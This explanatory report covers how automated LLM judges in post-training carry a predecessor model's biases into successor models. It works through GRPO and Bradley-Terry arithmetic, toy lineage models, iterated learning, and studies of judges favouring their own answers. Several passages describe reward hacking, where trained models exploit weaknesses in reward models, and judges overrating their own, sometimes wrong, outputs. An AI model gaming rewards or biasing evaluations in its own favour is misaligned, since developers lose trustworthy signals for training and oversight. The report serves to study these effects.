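# How automated judges carry a predecessor model's preferences into its successors

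## How a judge's scores become a new model's behaviour

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. This second phase, called post-training, requires some measure of which answers are good. A program can often check mathematics or code, but a person or an AI model has to judge most advice, explanation and fiction.

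People used to do most of the judging. Human raters are expensive, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that once a model nears human level in a field, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. Developers have therefore handed much of the work to automated judges, which are language models that score or compare model outputs. The judge is often an earlier model from the same developer, or a descendant of one. If it scores a certain tone or turn of phrase too highly, the new model may adopt it, and may later judge the next model.

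The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic had a language model pick the better of two answers according to a written principle. These picks replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled helpfulness. The researchers called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

### One prompt, four answers

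Suppose a developer is training a model to give better health advice. The prompt is a question about a headache that has lasted three days. The model writes four different answers, which it can do because it chooses each token partly at random.

The judge receives the question, an answer and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) asks the judge for a true-or-false verdict on every criterion, with a one-sentence reason. Software then turns the verdicts into one number, the reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each criterion has a weight, positive for things a medical answer should contain and negative for things it should not, and the reward is the normalized weighted total. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead reads the whole rubric at once and returns a single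 rating.

Say the four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of ten. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method from 2024, what matters is how each score compares with the others for the same prompt. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Some recipes, including the one in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), leave out the division, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the judge adds an undeserved point to any answer that opens with a particular reassuring phrase, and only answer B opens with it.

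| Answer | Fair score | Fair score minus mean (6) | Biased score | Biased score minus mean (6.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | 8 | +1.75 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 7 | +0.75 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.25 |
| D | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2.25 |

Training now makes answer B more likely, when it would otherwise have left B's probability unchanged. It also makes answer C less likely, although C's score is the same as before. One prompt changes the model very little, but the step repeats over thousands of prompts, and a phrase that earns a bonus every time becomes a little more likely with each repetition.

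If the judge had added the point to all four answers, the mean would also have risen by a point and nothing would have changed. Uniform harshness or leniency therefore doesn't affect this step. A bias affects it only by changing some answers' scores relative to others, so the trained model must produce the favoured trait in some answers but not in others. If all four answers contain the phrase, or none does, the bias has no effect.

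Dividing by the standard deviation means that, among equally good answers, a slight bias can steer training as strongly as a large one. If four answers deserve the same score and the judge gives one of them a bonus, that answer's advantage is the same whether the bonus is a tenth of a point or three points, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the bonus.

### Preference pairs and reward models

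Many judges compare answers instead of scoring them individually. If the judge prefers answer A to answer B, the developer records A as "chosen" and B as "rejected". Some methods train the new model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Others first use the pairs to train a reward model, which usually starts from an existing language model and outputs one number for how good a response is.

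The usual formula for this, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model. It treats every answer as having a hidden strength *r* and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability:

P(judge picks A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning. Since A did win, training widens the gap between the two scores. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no judge has compared, and reinforcement learning can use those scores.

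In *Constitutional AI*, a model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model acted as judge, choosing between them in a multiple-choice question. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with human helpfulness labels, trained a reward model on the mixture and used the reward model to train the assistant. A bias in the judge therefore reached the assistant only if it was regular enough for the reward model to learn.

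Judges and reward models have since become harder to tell apart. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a Qwen3 model from Alibaba on preference data as a *generative* reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. NVIDIA chose this type because it generalizes better than older Bradley-Terry models and so reduces reward hacking, where the trained model finds ways to score well without answering well. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this type compares every pair of answers to a prompt (eight answers would be 28 comparisons), and software combines the results into rewards.

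### How a predecessor reaches its successor

A predecessor, in what follows, is an earlier model, and its successor is a later one that a developer trained with the earlier model's weights, outputs or judgments. (The weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a model.) In a small imaginary pipeline, a developer who already has model A uses it in all three ways to build model B:

```
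A -- writes answers ----------------------> text that B trains on
A -- grades B's answers against a key ----> reward for B
A -- lends its weights --> judge J -------> reward for B
```

The top line shows the route by outputs, in which B imitates text that A wrote and picks up A's habits of style along with the content. In the middle line, A's judgments are the training signal. In the bottom line, the developer copies A's weights and trains the copy on human comparisons to make a judge, J, for open-ended questions. J may keep some of A's leanings even though A never graded the answers to those questions.

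If B shares a habit with A, the developer cannot tell from the habit alone which line carried it. To find out, the developer would have to retrain B with only one line changed, for example by replacing J with an unrelated judge.

NVIDIA's Nemotron series is a real pipeline with all of these lines and several more. The judge for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) started from a Qwen3 model. Two months later, NVIDIA built the judge for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from Ultra's own weights, taken after the first stage of post-training. The company wanted a judge of Ultra's size because it had noticed that more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in a reward model, particularly a smaller or less capable one.

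That judge then helped to train the next generation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a new variant of the judge, trained to reason more briefly, which compared each answer with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. NVIDIA used the scores to train an "alignment teacher", a version of the new model that specialized in chat. The final model learned from this teacher and several others. It wrote answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the teacher responsible for each prompt. The alignment teacher was responsible for 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this process and 30% in the second. The judge descended from Ultra therefore influenced the finished Nemotron 3.5 Super indirectly, through one of several teachers.

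Nemotron 3.5 Super also drew on models in its own family without using a judge. It began from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, then trained on a trillion tokens to match the next-token probabilities of Ultra's base model, the version before post-training. This is closely related to training on another model's outputs, although the new model matched Ultra's probabilities instead of copying text Ultra had written. Most of the model-written text came from other developers' models. Kimi K3 supplied solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro supplied proofs, and the chat data included recent answers from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma.

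A judge can also shape a successor by selecting its training data, without giving it any reward. For part of Ultra's chat data, another company's model, GLM-5, wrote several candidate answers and an NVIDIA judge picked which one to keep. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's training text in twelve Indian languages, Gemma 4 translated English documents and then graded its own translations from 0 to 100, with 75 as the pass mark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a model used for both tasks "may favor its own translations".

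Other developers tie the judge more or less closely to the model being trained. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored the new model's answers against a reference answer, which presumably leaves less room for the judge's preferences than an open question would. Qwen2.5 models also wrote trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training text. The tie is closest in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where the network in training also serves as the judge for tasks that are hard to verify, and DeepSeek trains it to answer and to judge at the same time.

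### Lineage, self-preference and perplexity

Lineage is the general term for these ties of descent. Two models are related if they have the same weights, one's weights derive from the other's, one trained on the other's outputs, or they belong to the same family. The ties differ in strength, and two models can have several at once.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A strong model that gives its own answers high marks may be right, so showing self-preference requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. Family bias is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models.

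One possible explanation for why judges favour both their own writing and that of related models is familiarity. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a given model, so lower perplexity means more familiar text. For example, a model that gives every token of a text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 on that text. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, and a related model's writing may too. A judge that rewarded text for being familiar would therefore favour itself and its relatives without having to recognize either.

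### Three claims that need separate evidence

To conclude that models are inheriting one another's preferences, we need to show that the judge favours models related to it, that this bias changes the trained model, and that the change persists over generations. Each of these could be true while the next is false, so evidence of the judge's bias is not enough.

Bias in a judge is the easiest of these to test, since it takes only a set of answers and an independent measure of their quality. But a biased judge need not produce a biased model. A bias that applies equally to every answer in a group cancels out, as the arithmetic above shows, and other parts of training may outweigh a bias that favours only some answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes post-training in its subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards", which is plausible for scattered errors that average out over many prompts,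 but much less so for an error that leans the same way every time. Tests of a reward model also don't predict its effect in training very well. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better model.

Showing that the judge's bias changes the trained model requires training runs that differ only in the judge, and a way to measure the results without relying on that judge. Ordinary experiments often lack such an independent measure. *MatrixReward* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on scores from a Qwen3.6 model, then used the same Qwen3.6 model to judge it on all four benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to test which training method earns more reward, which was the experiment's purpose, but it cannot distinguish better answers from answers that merely suit the judge.

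Persistence is even harder to establish. A trait that passes from judge to trained model may hold steady or grow in the next round, or it may fade if the developer brings in fresh human data or a different judge, as NVIDIA did when it moved from a Qwen-based judge to one built on Ultra. To find out which happens, researchers have to follow the trait through at least two successors, with the first serving as judge of the second.

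## What theory predicts when each model is judged by the one before it

How long a judge's leaning can last depends first on how far one round of training moves a model. For a common form of reinforcement learning, a short formula gives the answer. The developer rewards the model for high scores but subtracts a penalty as its answers drift away from those of the starting model. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show where training ends up if it finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty:

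new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still need rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here β is one divided by the strength of the penalty, so a large β means a weak penalty and a strong pull from the reward. (Korbak and colleagues use β for the penalty itself and divide by it, which comes to the same thing.)

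*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that, at the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means reward − (1/β) × log(new probability ÷ old probability) must have the same value for every answer, and rearranging this gives the formula.

Without the penalty, the best solution is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the scores were perfectly accurate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing reward, whereas many researchers had blamed insufficient exploration.

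Now suppose that a model writes half its answers in style A and half in style B, and that the two styles are equally good. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes the rescaling:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose the judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives style A an extra 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, β is 10 and the exponent is 0.5, so the odds of style A rise from 1:1 to about 1.65:1 and the model uses it 62% of the time. With a penalty of 0.01, the exponent is 5 and the model uses style A over 99% of the time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such low penalties are common and tend to leave only one kind of answer.

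GX-Chen and colleagues also conclude from the same arithmetic that if two answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, however weak the penalty. A perfectly fair judge therefore does not remove the starting model's preferences.

### A toy model of a lineage

A preference is easier to track across generations in log-odds. Let x be the natural logarithm of a model's odds of using style A over style B. An even split is x = 0, and x = 0.2 means the model uses style A about 55% of the time. One round of training adds β × (reward of A − reward of B) to x.

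Suppose each model judges the next and favours whichever style it writes more often, so that the reward difference is *a* times the judge's own x. Experiments would have to show whether real judges behave this way, but the assumption lets us calculate what would follow if they did.

If the developer starts every generation from a fresh base model with log-odds x0, then

x(next) = x0 + β·a·x

As long as β·a is below 1, this settles at x0 ÷ (1 − β·a). If the developer instead continues training from the last model's weights, the new model already has its predecessor's leaning before the judging begins, and

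x(next) = x + β·a·x = (1 + β·a)·x

The log-odds stay constant only if they start at zero. Otherwise, they move further from zero by the same percentage with each model. The table takes x0 = 0.2 and β·a = 0.5. It also shows the case where the developer gives half the weight to a second judge that is indifferent between the styles, which cuts β·a to 0.25. Each cell gives the log-odds and, in brackets, the share of answers in style A.

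| Generation | Fresh base, full weight | Continued weights, full weight | Fresh base, half weight | Continued weights, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 (55%) | 0.20 (55%) | 0.20 (55%) | 0.20 (55%) |
| 1 | 0.30 (57%) | 0.30 (57%) | 0.25 (56%) | 0.25 (56%) |
| 2 | 0.35 (59%) | 0.45 (61%) | 0.26 (57%) | 0.31 (58%) |
| 5 | 0.39 (60%) | 1.52 (82%) | 0.27 (57%) | 0.61 (65%) |
| 10 | 0.40 (60%) | 11.53 (over 99.9%) | 0.27 (57%) | 1.86 (87%) |

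The two kinds of pipeline give the same result after one generation, so an experiment that stops there cannot show whether a leaning will level off or take over. When each model is trained from a fresh base, the leaning doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and stays there, and halving the judge's weight removes two-thirds of that increase. When each model continues from its predecessor's weights, halving the judge's weight only slows the growth, so the leaning doubles about every three generations instead of in less than two.

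Many real successors fall between these cases. Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, began from its predecessor's weights but was then trained on a trillion more tokens, which may have changed its habits. Suppose a new model keeps half of its predecessor's leaning and takes the other half from a fresh base. With β·a at 0.5, x then rises by 0.1 every generation. So a judge whose influence would level off if every model started from a fresh base could make the leaning grow without limit if part of it carried over.

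This model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real pipeline. It assumes that a judge's bias is proportional to its own habit, that *a* and β never change, and that every round of training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that the styles are equally good and that nothing else in the pipeline affects the choice between them. The last assumption is particularly doubtful, because even a "fresh" base model may have trained on text that earlier models wrote, in which case x0 would also change from one generation to the next.

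### Retraining on selected outputs

A developer can get much the same effect without reinforcement learning by training each model on the best of the last model's outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They considered image generators that offer users several versions of a picture. Each user keeps one, and the chosen pictures become the next model's training data. Similarly, an NVIDIA judge picked among GLM-5's answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat data.

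If users choose from a very large number of candidates, one round of retraining multiplies each picture's probability by e^reward, which is the earlier formula with β equal to 1. When the users' taste stays the same, the exponents add up, so *t* rounds of retraining equal a single round of reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/*t*. A reward advantage of only 0.1 would raise an option's share from 50% to 52% after one round, 73% after ten and 99% after fifty. A small number of candidates slows this down. With four candidates, for instance, no picture's probability can more than quadruple in one round. In either case, only outputs with the maximum reward eventually remain.

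Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a model that generates small images in ten classes. In each round it made 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it had chosen. This reward didn't specify a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions drifted apart. The second run is the better analogy for an automated judge, whose rubric may not mention style.

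That theory assumes a judge that never changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the published work closest to the toy model. In it, users select the outputs, and their tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. If the model trains only on its own selected outputs, any output can win permanently if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' tastes. If enough outside data enters every round, there is only one possible end point, regardless of the start.

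In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds. Airplanes rose from about 10% of its images to over 95% when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training batch consisted of real images, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares in both runs. However, the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Their initial preferences therefore probably explain the dominance of a single class much more than feedback between users and model does, and this result adds little to what Ferbach and colleagues had already found.

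### How much outside data is enough

In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, when users initially preferred airplanes and half of each batch was real data, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each ended at between 6% and 8% of images. With 80% real data, each ended at 10% or 11%, about an equal share. But a batch with only a third real data kept all four above 8% when the researchers chose that third to favour the classes at risk. The content of the real data can therefore matter as much as the amount.

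The mathematical guarantees have much stricter conditions. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model stays within a fixed distance of the outside data, but only if selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of candidates in each choice. With four candidates, that means less than a quarter. Wei and colleagues prove that there is a single end point, but only when almost none of the data is model-made. For users who choose as sharply as those in the experiment, the proof requires model-made images to be less than one ten-billionth of each batch, whereas they made up a tenth in the stable runs. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative, and the practical threshold has to be found by experiment.

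Outside data can also fail when the selection is bad enough. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who deliberately selected the wrong outputs.

Fresh human labels may protect less than fresh human writing if the labels cover only the model's own answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied pipelines that repeatedly retrain the reward model on answers from the model being trained. That model finds answers the reward model overrates and produces more of them. These answers then dominate the reward model's next training set and can reinforce the error. This happened in simulations even though the labels were accurate, particularly when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. A mistake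 can therefore persist over several rounds even if no judge prefers its own style. Gauthier and colleagues prevented this, in simulations and with a small Llama model, by adding a penalty for outputs that would distort the reward model's next version.

### Iterated learning

Researchers on language evolution have studied a similar chain for much longer. In iterated learning, each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, works out a language that could have produced them, and then produces sentences for the next learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) asked what such a chain leads to if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to every possible language before hearing any sentences, and updates it to a posterior after hearing them.

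If each learner samples a language from its posterior, the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language is the probability that the prior gave it. This probability doesn't depend on the first speaker's language or on how much speech each learner heard.

In their example with two languages, 10% of learners who hear language B come away speaking A, and 5% of those who hear A come away speaking B. A's long-run share is then 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or two-thirds, whichever language the chain starts with, and each generation closes 15% of the remaining gap to that share. The exception is a chain in which nobody ever mislearns, which keeps the language it started with.

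If learners always choose the most probable language instead, the outcome depends on how much information passes between generations as well as on the prior. A learner whose prior favours language A by 60 to 40, and who hears nothing informative, will choose A 60% of the time by sampling but every time by picking the most probable language. Repetition can thus turn a weak bias into an almost universal pattern. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* discusses this possibility for human languages.

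It isn't obvious which kind of learner a language model resembles. Models usually choose their words at random, but they may not choose their underlying hypotheses that way. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for telling the two kinds of learner apart.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assumed sampling and ran chains with GPT-4. One task used 100 chains of 12 steps. At each step, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads, and that estimate was used to generate the next ten flips. The estimates gradually moved towards 0 and 1, as they do when people perform the task. Because GPT-4's weights never changed, this reveals one model's expectations but isn't direct evidence of what training passes to another.

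### A test with ten generations of training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran the chain by training two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on all or some of them, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. They compared three ways of choosing the training text: keeping everything, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that scored best on three language tasks, as scored by a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. They repeated every condition five times.

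Without a filter, the LLaMA chain lost rare features first. The variety of its rarest sentence constructions fell to 32% of the original level, while the most common constructions kept 88% of theirs. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificially regular text, the score ended at 0.33. The final scores were close despite the very different starting texts, as the theory of convergence to a shared prior would predict. Verb regularity was still rising at the tenth generation, so the experiment does not show where it would settle.

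The filters are most relevant to judging. Random selection made almost no difference, with a final consistency score of 0.33. Selection by quality kept the score at 0.48 and limited the loss of irregular verbs to 15%. This benefit probably came from choosing more useful passages, not from the scoring model rewarding familiar text. The scoring model belonged to the same family as one of the writers, but a scorer from a different family, Flan-T5-XL, confirmed the effect. A judge from a model's own family can evidently slow the decay of that model's language. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the chain also picked up the judge's tastes.

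### Judging compared with imitation

Iterated learning describes training on a predecessor's outputs well. It describes judging less well, because the new model writes all the candidates and the judge only changes how often each kind appears. A judge's scores alone therefore cannot give a model phrases it would never have produced by itself, whereas imitation can.

Imitation and selection also produce leanings of different strengths. A chain of imitators that sample from their posteriors ends with the leaning that was in the prior. In the toy model with fresh bases, selection ends with a stronger leaning than the base model's, at a log-odds of 0.4 rather than 0.2. Griffiths and Kalish similarly distinguish selection, in which languages spread because they benefit their speakers, from change that comes from learning alone. Judging by a predecessor is a form of selection in which the previous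 generation's preferences determine fitness. A developer who uses both the predecessor's text and its scores, as many do, runs both processes at once.

Under both accounts, one model's peculiarities should fade if every generation restarts from the same base. Suppose that the first judge in the toy model comes from outside the lineage and strongly prefers style B, at x = −2. With fresh bases, and each later model judging the next, the log-odds run −0.8, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, approaching the same 0.4 as before. With continued weights, that first judge permanently shifts the lineage to preferring style B. The first successor again lands at −0.8, but the next two reach −1.2 and −1.8, because each judge now prefers style B and passes on a stronger preference for it.

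## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

The toy model assumed that a judge favours its own writing style. To test for this bias, researchers usually have two models answer the same questions, then ask one of them to pick the better answer to each, without saying which model wrote which. They generally show the judge each pair in both orders, because many judges tend to favour an answer for its position, some preferring the first and others the second.

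A judge that picks its own answers 80% of the time may simply write better ones, so researchers need a baseline for its choices. They have used human votes, the verdicts of other models, questions with known answers, and the judge's verdicts on answers it didn't write. The results depend heavily on the baseline, and GPT-4 looks strongly biased towards itself in one of the experiments below and biased against itself in another.

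### Recognition or familiarity

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges prefer their own writing because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model which summaries it had written and which were better. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

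Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, objected that this work didn't compare the models' verdicts with human ones. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They measured bias as how much more often a judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer than with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, so its bias was 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Three of the others had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

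Wataoka and colleagues proposed that familiarity causes the bias. The two explanations predict different results for text that another model wrote but the judge finds familiar. If recognition causes the bias, the judge should not favour this text unless it mistakes the text for its own. If familiarity causes it, the judge should favour the text as much as its own writing.

To test this explanation, Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of both answers in each pair for six open models. Four of the six leaned towards the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Four of the six also picked their own answers about as often as another model's when the difference in perplexity was the same. The models' own answers tended to have lower perplexity, as the explanation requires. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias,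 so they could not test the explanation on it.

Human votes are also a less reliable reference than they seem when one model is much better than the other. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs behind its score. If they picked the worse answer by mistake 5% of the time, about 100 of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would disagree with all of those mistaken votes and have a bias score of about 0.36. GPT-4's score of 0.52 is still higher, but a large part of it could come from mistaken votes.

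### Other models as the measure of quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced human votes with "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of these three came from the same family as any of the open models under test. They measured a judge's bias as the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment picks that judge's answer.

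Suppose that a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and that the panel is always right.

| | Its own answer is better | Its own answer is worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge picks the rival's answer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge awards itself 70 wins to the rival's 30, a lead of 40 points. The panel would award it 60 to 40, so 20 points of the lead are deserved. The bias score is 70 − 60, or 10 points, which equals the 16 wins the judge awarded itself but didn't deserve minus the 6 it deserved but didn't award itself.

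The correction can reverse the conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, which makes Qwen look slightly biased towards its own answers. But the panel picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own.

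To check the panel, people compared 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The panel gave the large model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%, but the two agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. The panel is therefore better at estimating a model's overall win rate than at judging individual pairs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. When the opponent was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, overrated itself by 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-weight version overrated itself by 2.1. But incompetence would produce the same pattern. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer in half of all comparisons, and if its answers deserved to win only 5% of them, its bias score would be 45 points. A weak model is likely to both write and judge answers poorly, so guessing can register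 as self-preference on this measure.

### Pairs of equal quality

If both answers in every pair are equally good, an unbiased judge should prefer its own half the time. A judge that picks at random would do the same, so its random choices would not distort the measurement. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared equally good answers in a study with 20 models and 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

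Each model then judged pairs containing its own answer, and the researchers counted a choice only if the model made it in both orders. They measured bias by subtracting a baseline from the rate at which the model chose its own answer. The baseline was how often the same model, judging pairs of other models' answers, chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

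So self-preference isn't a general property of language models, at least when quality is equal. It also wasn't related to a model's ability to judge. Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 comparisons in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 of the 20 models chose it at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points. Some of the other seven did little better than chance, so their bias scores mean little.

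The answers in each "equal" pair are only approximately equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, which is twice the difference allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts checked pairs that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, and agreed with the classification as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

The baseline doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues also describe it as doing so. Since the designated answer is arbitrary, the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge sticks to its choice when the order changes, whatever style it prefers. It therefore corrects for judges that choose by position, but a judge that prefers bullet points and also writes in them would still appear to favour itself. This may matter little for training, because a successor could pick up a preference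 for bullet points whether or not its judge knew who had written the answers.

### Questions with a right answer

Mathematics, factual questions and programming allow a more objective test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They call a judge's preference for its own answer "legitimate" if that answer was correct and "harmful" if it wasn't.

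Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate, in that the answers they favoured were correct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer over another model's, it was right 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also better judges of solutions. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it picked its own 86% of the time, compared with 33% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to favour their own answer when it is wrong.

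The 86% figure comes from few cases. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, 53% of the time against GPT-4o, and 50% of the time against Mistral Small. A model this strong would rarely be wrong on a problem that the weakest opponents solved, so some of the seven percentages must come from only a few problems.

A more basic difficulty is that a judge may pick its own wrong answer only because it still doesn't know the right one. If a model has worked out that the answer is 42, it will tend to think that a solution ending in 42 is correct, whoever wrote it.

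### Another model's wrong answer as a control

To address this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took the cases in which the judge's answer was worse than the opponent's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that was also worse, and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is the difference between how often the judge picked its own worse answer and how often it picked the other model's. In the worked example, the judge picked its own answer in 16 of the 40 cases where it was worse. If it also picked another model's worse answer in 14 of the 40, only 2 of the 16 undeserved wins would be due to self-preference.

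The researchers applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, including the three by Panickssery and colleagues and the two Chen teams. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. No self-preference remained in the news summaries, where GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to pick its own summary when it was the worse one than to pick another model's worse summary. Roytburg and colleagues did not retest the finding that training a model to recognize its own summaries made it prefer them more, so their results don't overturn it.

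Individual judges varied widely around the 10.4% average. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models on everyday requests, where a panel of other models decided which answers were worse.

| Judge's size (billions of weights) | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
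| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chooses its own worse answer half the time, but it chooses other models' worse answers just as often. The largest judge makes the fewest mistakes, yet more than half of its mistakes in its own favour disappear when another model is the author. This largely resolves the disagreement about size. Larger judges give themselves fewer undeserved wins, as Chen, Wang and colleagues found, but a larger share of those wins depends on who wrote the answer.

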